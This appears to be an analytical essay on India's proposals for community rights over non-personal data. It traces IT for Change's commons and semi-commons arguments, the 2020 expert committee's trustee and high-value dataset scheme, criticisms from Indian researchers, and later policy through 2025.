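A dataset is much harder to match to a community than a forest, which usually has a village next to it. Data about a single taxi ride describes a driver, a passenger, a street and a city. Singh and Gurumurthy accept that community boundaries will overlap and stay vague. They suggest starting with groups that are fairly easy to recognise, such as the farmers of a region or the parents and teachers of a school, and otherwise using the whole city or one of its districts.

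Singh and Gurumurthy would fill the remaining gap with a legal fiction, which is something the law treats as true even if nobody can prove it or everybody knows it is false. For example, many laws treat a company as a person, and this works well enough. Singh and Gurumurthy judge the fiction by whether it leads to a workable system of data sharing, in which a regulator decides whether a trustee is suitable and whether enough people take part.

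A company has registered directors, so a court knows who may speak for it. The users of a taxi app have no equivalent, so the regulator would have to choose their representative as well as assume that they form a community. If the only aim were to share data, a law could require sharing without mentioning communities. But advocates of community rights brought communities in to give people a say, so the legal fiction that a community exists must also be judged by whether it does that.

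Fia and van Maanen find that writers on collective data governance use "community" to mean quite different groups, including people harmed by data, people who choose to pool it, and city dwellers looking for ways to meet local needs. A group that people joined voluntarily can make rules and expel members, but people who appear in the same dataset may never have met. In an earlier article, *Data commons* (2024), van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia distinguish "thin" ideas of community, which suit any group anywhere, from "thick" ones, which require attention to a group's politics and to who chooses its rules, though the two can overlap.

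The proposed Act mostly uses the thin idea. Crop data that helps a village's landowners raise rents may hurt its labourers. Singh's example of the religious minority is more worrying. If the nearest unit of government is trustee for the neighbourhood, data about the minority could end up with the council it most fears. The minority could ask for its own trustee, but it would have to persuade the National Data Trust, and the neighbourhood would still have a claim to many of the same records. Singh and Gurumurthy recognised in 2021 that trustees may favour some people over others and that governments may gain too much power. They rightly answered that this is a matter of building good institutions, but most of that work remains to be done.

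### From commons to semi-commons

IT for Change itself soon moved away from the comparison with natural resources. In *Governing the abstract object of data* (June 2021), Gurumurthy and Chami wrote that community resource traditions may be a useful moral guide but that "these models cannot be replicated in data", because data is intangible and gives rise to multiple communities. Gurumurthy had co-written the paper built on those traditions five months earlier.

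She and Nandini Chami proposed a "semi-commons" instead, and developed it in *Governing the Resource of Data*, a 2022 working paper. Cherian explains in *Who should govern our data?* that data has a physical layer of infrastructure, a layer of machine-readable records, and a layer of meaning, which is the information in those records. Under a semi-commons, a company that owns the sensors and the database should not get exclusive rights to the information. It may use and profit from the raw data it has collected, but others can claim access too.

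Different groups would have different rights to data. Individuals could see data about themselves. Public agencies could obtain raw and pooled non-personal data from companies if a specific law allowed it for a public purpose, and private organisations could obtain such data on conditions set by economic and social policy. Cherian gives the example of Barcelona, where residents can contribute data to a city commons on terms they choose, and local companies and cooperatives can use it.

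This avoids much of the boundary problem. A city's transport department could ask for traffic speeds under a statute without anyone first having to decide which community owned them. But it weakens the community's position. Cherian's list of people who can seek data includes no community trustee, so it isn't clear who could refuse access on behalf of the religious minority. Legislators would have to write that protection into the conditions. Gurumurthy's 2026 call for communities to have a right to opt out of datasets would restore some of the community's power to refuse access.

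The semi-commons doesn't settle who owns the company's traffic forecasts either. Gurumurthy and Chami say derived data and intelligence need further work, and they look to an international framework for part of the answer.

In her later UN submission, Gurumurthy still places data in the "societal commons", but for a different reason. She calls it a relational resource that arises from dealings between people and becomes more valuable as others combine it and find new uses for it. Her argument no longer depends on the claim that overuse depletes data, and it fits the 2021 argument for sharing better than the 2020 brief did.

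IT for Change has also turned to more local work, publishing a 2023 study by Aditya Singh and Divij Joshi on the histories and practices of community data governance in the Global South. Méndez de Andés and Sonmez (2026) wrote *Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem* for a joint project with the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data. The project aims to work with civil society groups and people's movements to develop separate principles for different sectors. This gives the people concerned a part in writing the rules, whereas a single national Act would have left their involvement until later.

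## India's proposals on non-personal data

Indian policy first treated community data as a privacy issue. In July 2018 an expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, compared data drawn from many people to a natural resource whose owner is hard to identify. It recommended a law to protect the privacy of identifiable groups that had contributed to such data, according to a government memorandum reproduced on the legal news site SCC Online.

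By February 2019 officials were more interested in ownership. The draft national e-commerce policy described a country's data as "a national asset, that the government holds in trust", and compared it to a mine or to radio spectrum, according to Scroll.in's *Draft e-commerce policy says data is a national asset*. A commentary on Mondaq points out that the policy treated a group's data as the group's collective property, but also claimed all data generated in India for Indians as a whole. In *Reclaiming the person in non-personal data*, Kovacs and Jain object that an idea meant to protect groups had become a way to hand their data to the government or to community leaders.

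In September 2019 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed an eight-member committee to advise it on non-personal data. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chaired it. The committee published a draft report in July 2020, received more than 1,500 comments and completed a revised version that December.

### How much Singh shaped the proposals

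MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020) lists eight members, including Singh as the representative of IT for Change. Three others were government officials. The remaining four were a technology entrepreneur, a computer science professor, the president of the Indian software industry association NASSCOM, and Gopalakrishnan.

IT for Change's directors write in its *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021) that, as the only NGO on the committee, the organisation could shape "the nuts and bolts" of the policy. *Responsible Technology in a Digital Society*, a report for funders, also says that IT for Change's concept of community data helped shape the committee's work. But the government was already using the term and comparing data to a shared resource before it appointed Singh. He had worked on an early draft of the e-commerce policy, but there is no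 evidence that he wrote the policy's language on data.

The committee's December report bases community rights on five principles from the governance of forests, genes and traditional knowledge. A paper by Singh and Gurumurthy set out the same five principles a month later, and the two documents share a footnote on the Constitution almost word for word. Singh probably wrote those passages of the report, though he may have borrowed them for the paper. His January 2020 brief with Gurumurthy had also divided data into public, private and community data and proposed trustees, six months before the committee's first draft did the same. He had already been on the committee for four months when the brief came out, so he and the committee may have influenced each other.

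The committee didn't accept everything Singh wanted. It listed a community's prior consent among the five principles but didn't apply it. Singh and Gurumurthy suppose that the committee didn't want to suggest that companies would need permission to collect Indian data. The committee also let companies keep the inferences they draw from data, though the Digital Justice Manifesto had said these should belong to the people concerned.

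### Data as infrastructure

The economic case for the committee's plan is that data has become infrastructure. IT for Change's *Treating Data as Commons*, an article first published in The Hindu, compares society's data to roads and electricity, which governments owned or closely regulated so that every business could use them. Companies would likewise share a sector's basic data rather than duplicate it, and compete on the services they build with it.

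Singh and Gurumurthy argue that a government couldn't buy the data it needs. They say that companies that won't share their most important data voluntarily won't sell it at a reasonable price either, and that data bought once would soon be out of date, because digital services need a continuous supply. They conclude that the law has to make companies share.

This is most convincing for facts that many firms need in the same form, such as the condition of a road. Even there, a second company's measurements can reveal mistakes in the first's. Rathi, Nair and colleagues, researchers at India's Centre for Internet and Society, warned that compulsory sharing could spread faulty data and discourage investment. They also feared it would take away small firms' advantage over richer ones.

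*Rationale for Non-Personal Data (NPD) Governance* (Bawa, 2021) summarises a January 2021 session at which Singh responded to start-ups. He advised them to compete on intelligent services rather than rely on "data hoarding" for their advantage. He added that many start-ups plan only to sell themselves to a large technology company, which further strengthens the large companies. The regulator would introduce sharing one dataset at a time, starting with health. Singh's advice suits a start-up that needs other people's data, but not one whose only product is a dataset that was hard to collect.

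Companies can also object that their data is a trade secret. Singh and Gurumurthy reply that India has no trade secrets statute. Protection comes mainly from contracts and from principles of fairness that courts apply, and it binds people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as employees. In their view, it gives a company no defence against a law that orders disclosure.

India has promised to protect trade secrets under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Singh and Gurumurthy point out that the agreement has no direct force in Indian law and doesn't protect information "readily accessible" to people in the same business. They claim that any similar business could collect community data, but few people would call data readily accessible if it took thousands of vehicles to collect. Another government could also bring a trade dispute against India, whatever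 Indian courts decided.

The committee accepted that a secret compilation might deserve protection even if the raw facts in it did not, and it exempted trade secrets from sharing. But it doubted that such protection would stop the government from taking the data by eminent domain, the government's power to acquire private property for compensation.

Singh and Gurumurthy wanted the state to hold data in trust rather than take it over. They would leave decisions to the most local body able to make them. For example, hospitals and districts could keep and govern health data instead of sending it all to a ministry.

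The personal data bill then before Parliament would have let the central government order any company to hand over non-personal data for planning policy or targeting services, as PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary* explains. The committee wanted to remove non-personal data from that bill and cover it in a separate law.

### How a start-up would get a carmaker's data

The committee explained its system with an example about road safety. Carmakers collect data about roads through sensors in their vehicles. A carmaker with more data than a set threshold would register once as a "data business", without needing a licence. It would also disclose roughly how much data it has and where it stores it.

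The carmaker would also give a new regulator, the Non-Personal Data Authority, its metadata, which here means the names of the fields it records. A hospital's metadata might show that the hospital records each patient's age, weight and symptoms, but would not include those details for any patient. Any organisation registered in India could search the directory of metadata but not download it.

A data trustee, which could be a government body or a non-profit, would learn from the directory that the carmakers have road data. It would then ask the Authority to approve a high-value dataset on road safety. The Authority would check that the dataset served the public, that the trustee could manage it and that a minimum number of community organisations had expressed interest. The committee left that minimum for the Authority to set.

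Once it had approval, the trustee would ask all the major carmakers for the data fields it needed. The carmakers could charge for preparing the data but not for collecting it. If a carmaker refused, the Authority would decide whether it had to comply. The trustee would combine the carmakers' data with public traffic data, and a start-up could use the result to recommend safe routes with few bumps. The start-up would have to be registered in India and might pay a small fee. An individual driver could not request the data, even if her own car had produced some of it.

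The committee proposed limits on what a trustee could demand. Private companies would share totals, averages and selected fields of raw data, but not complete raw datasets or inferences. The committee also exempted trade secrets, information about a company's employees and internal processes, and any data whose release would probably violate the privacy of a person or group. Outsourcing firms would not have to share data they process for clients.

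Some of the committee's suggested trustees fit the idea of community rights well, such as a farmers' organisation managing soil and rainfall data for its district. But the committee also suggested that an industry body like NASSCOM could be trustee for a register of the skills of all IT professionals in India. NASSCOM represents the companies that employ them, and its president was on the committee. Singh wanted workers to have collective rights over data about their work, but under this proposal the employers' association would exercise those rights.

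### What changed between July and December

The July draft would have put much more pressure on private companies. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, any entity could have asked a company for data, even for an economic purpose such as giving competitors a level playing field. If the company refused, the Authority would have weighed the social, public and economic benefits of sharing. DSCI's *Member Consultation*, a summary by an Indian industry body for data protection, lists this economic purpose as a ground for compulsory sharing.

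| | July 2020 draft | December 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask a company for data | Any entity, including a competitor | The trustee of an approved high-value dataset |
| What the company can charge | Nothing for raw data, and a fair price for data to which it has added significant value | Reasonable processing costs, but nothing for collection |
| Who acts as trustee | Usually a government body | A government body or a non-profit |
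| Anonymising personal data | The person has to consent | The company gives notice and the person can opt out |

In December the committee made no recommendation on sharing for business purposes, because companies already share data with one another by agreement. It limited compulsory sharing to high-value datasets that serve the public good.

The retreat was only partial, because a competitor could still ask the trustee for whatever a company had put into a high-value dataset, even though it could no longer demand data from the company directly. The committee also counted help for new businesses among the public benefits that could justify such a dataset.

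Open access would work against the aim of reducing dependence on American and Chinese platforms, since a foreign company could apply through an Indian subsidiary. The committee warned that large organisations registered in India but controlled from abroad might use the datasets disproportionately, and left the Authority to deal with the problem.

### The Indian criticisms

Kovacs and Jain, writing for the Internet Democracy Project, a research group, argued that no method of anonymising data is completely safe. They cited a study of three million Germans' browsing histories, in which ten web addresses could be enough to identify someone. The committee's examples also carry this risk. For a traffic dataset, it suggested asking ride-hailing companies for the start time, end time and location of rides. Somebody who knew when a neighbour left for work could probably find her trips in the data.

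The committee agreed that the danger was real and proposed an opt-out. Companies would tell people that their data might be anonymised and let them refuse, but a refusal would not affect data already anonymised. If anyone re-identified the data, privacy law would apply to it again, though by then the harm might be done. A company that followed approved standards and fixed the weakness quickly would be protected from liability. Oddly, if a person refused, the company could still keep her data in a form that identified her.

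Kovacs and Jain objected more fundamentally to treating data about people as a resource at all. When a government tracks a patient through a quarantine app, they argued, it values the data because the data lets it keep her body in one place. They also thought the committee had misunderstood how groups form. Software can sort people into a group they have never heard of and treat them worse because of what it has learned from others.

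The committee would have let any non-profit linked to a community complain to the Authority about harm. This could help a village or a trade union, but people who don't know that software has grouped them together are unlikely to complain. Kovacs and Jain asked instead for audits of algorithms, a duty to justify automated decisions, and penalties. These measures would deal with such harms more directly. Gurumurthy later made a similar argument for regulating what people do with data.

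Rathi and colleagues focused on the government's role. They pointed out that it is one of the largest players in the data market, though the July draft presented it as a regulator and catalyst. A government body could request data and then make itself the trustee for it. They wanted communities to choose their own trustees, and police to need a court's permission to get data. They also opposed starting with health data because leaks could do so much harm.

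The December report partly addressed the criticisms. The committee allowed non-profits to be trustees and required trustees to show community support and set up a complaints procedure. But it didn't let communities elect their trustees, and four of its seven examples of trustees were public bodies. The Authority would have no power to review requests made for national security or policing, which the committee left to existing law. Singh still expected to start with health data in January 2021. The main criticism still applied, because officials could control both the requests and the data.

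The proposals also raised legal doubts. Rathi and colleagues thought that a level playing field for "Indian actors" alone might break World Trade Organization rules against discrimination. *Issue 105 Response Second Draft Report on NPD Governance Framework*, a submission on the December version, asked for more clarity on the definition of non-personal data and its overlap with existing proprietary rights. On copyright, the committee reasonably answered that taking a few specified fields from a database doesn't copy its original design. Its constitutional argument is now weak because it relied on the broad reading of "material resources" that the Supreme Court rejected in 2024.

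Nigam, who was outside the committee, also defended community data rights in *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, a column for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy. Nigam found substantial gaps in the July draft but thought it would be a mistake to reject the rights because of them. This is a fair view of the principle, but the gaps included how a community gets its trustee. Without an answer, a right held by the community may in practice belong to whichever official or association acts for it.

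### What India did next

In September 2021, IT for Change's directors still hoped the government would release the policy soon. That December, a joint committee of Parliament disagreed with the experts and proposed one law and one regulator for both personal and non-personal data. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022.

MeitY published a draft National Data Governance Framework Policy in May 2022. It dealt mainly with the government's own non-personal data, which departments would make available to researchers and start-ups through a common platform. The government would create an India Data Management Office to set the rules. The draft only encouraged private companies to contribute data, and it did not provide for community trustees.

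The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, covers only personal data in digital form. Neither the Act nor its rules, which the government published in November 2025, require a company to share non-personal data with a community, a trustee or a competitor. They don't include the opt-out from anonymisation either. The government can still demand some company data under other laws, but those laws don't give a share of the data's value to the people it describes.

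The government has built some of the shared infrastructure that IT for Change wanted, but without the requirement that companies share data. In March 2025 it opened AIKosh, a platform that offers datasets and models to Indian AI developers. Companies can contribute data voluntarily.
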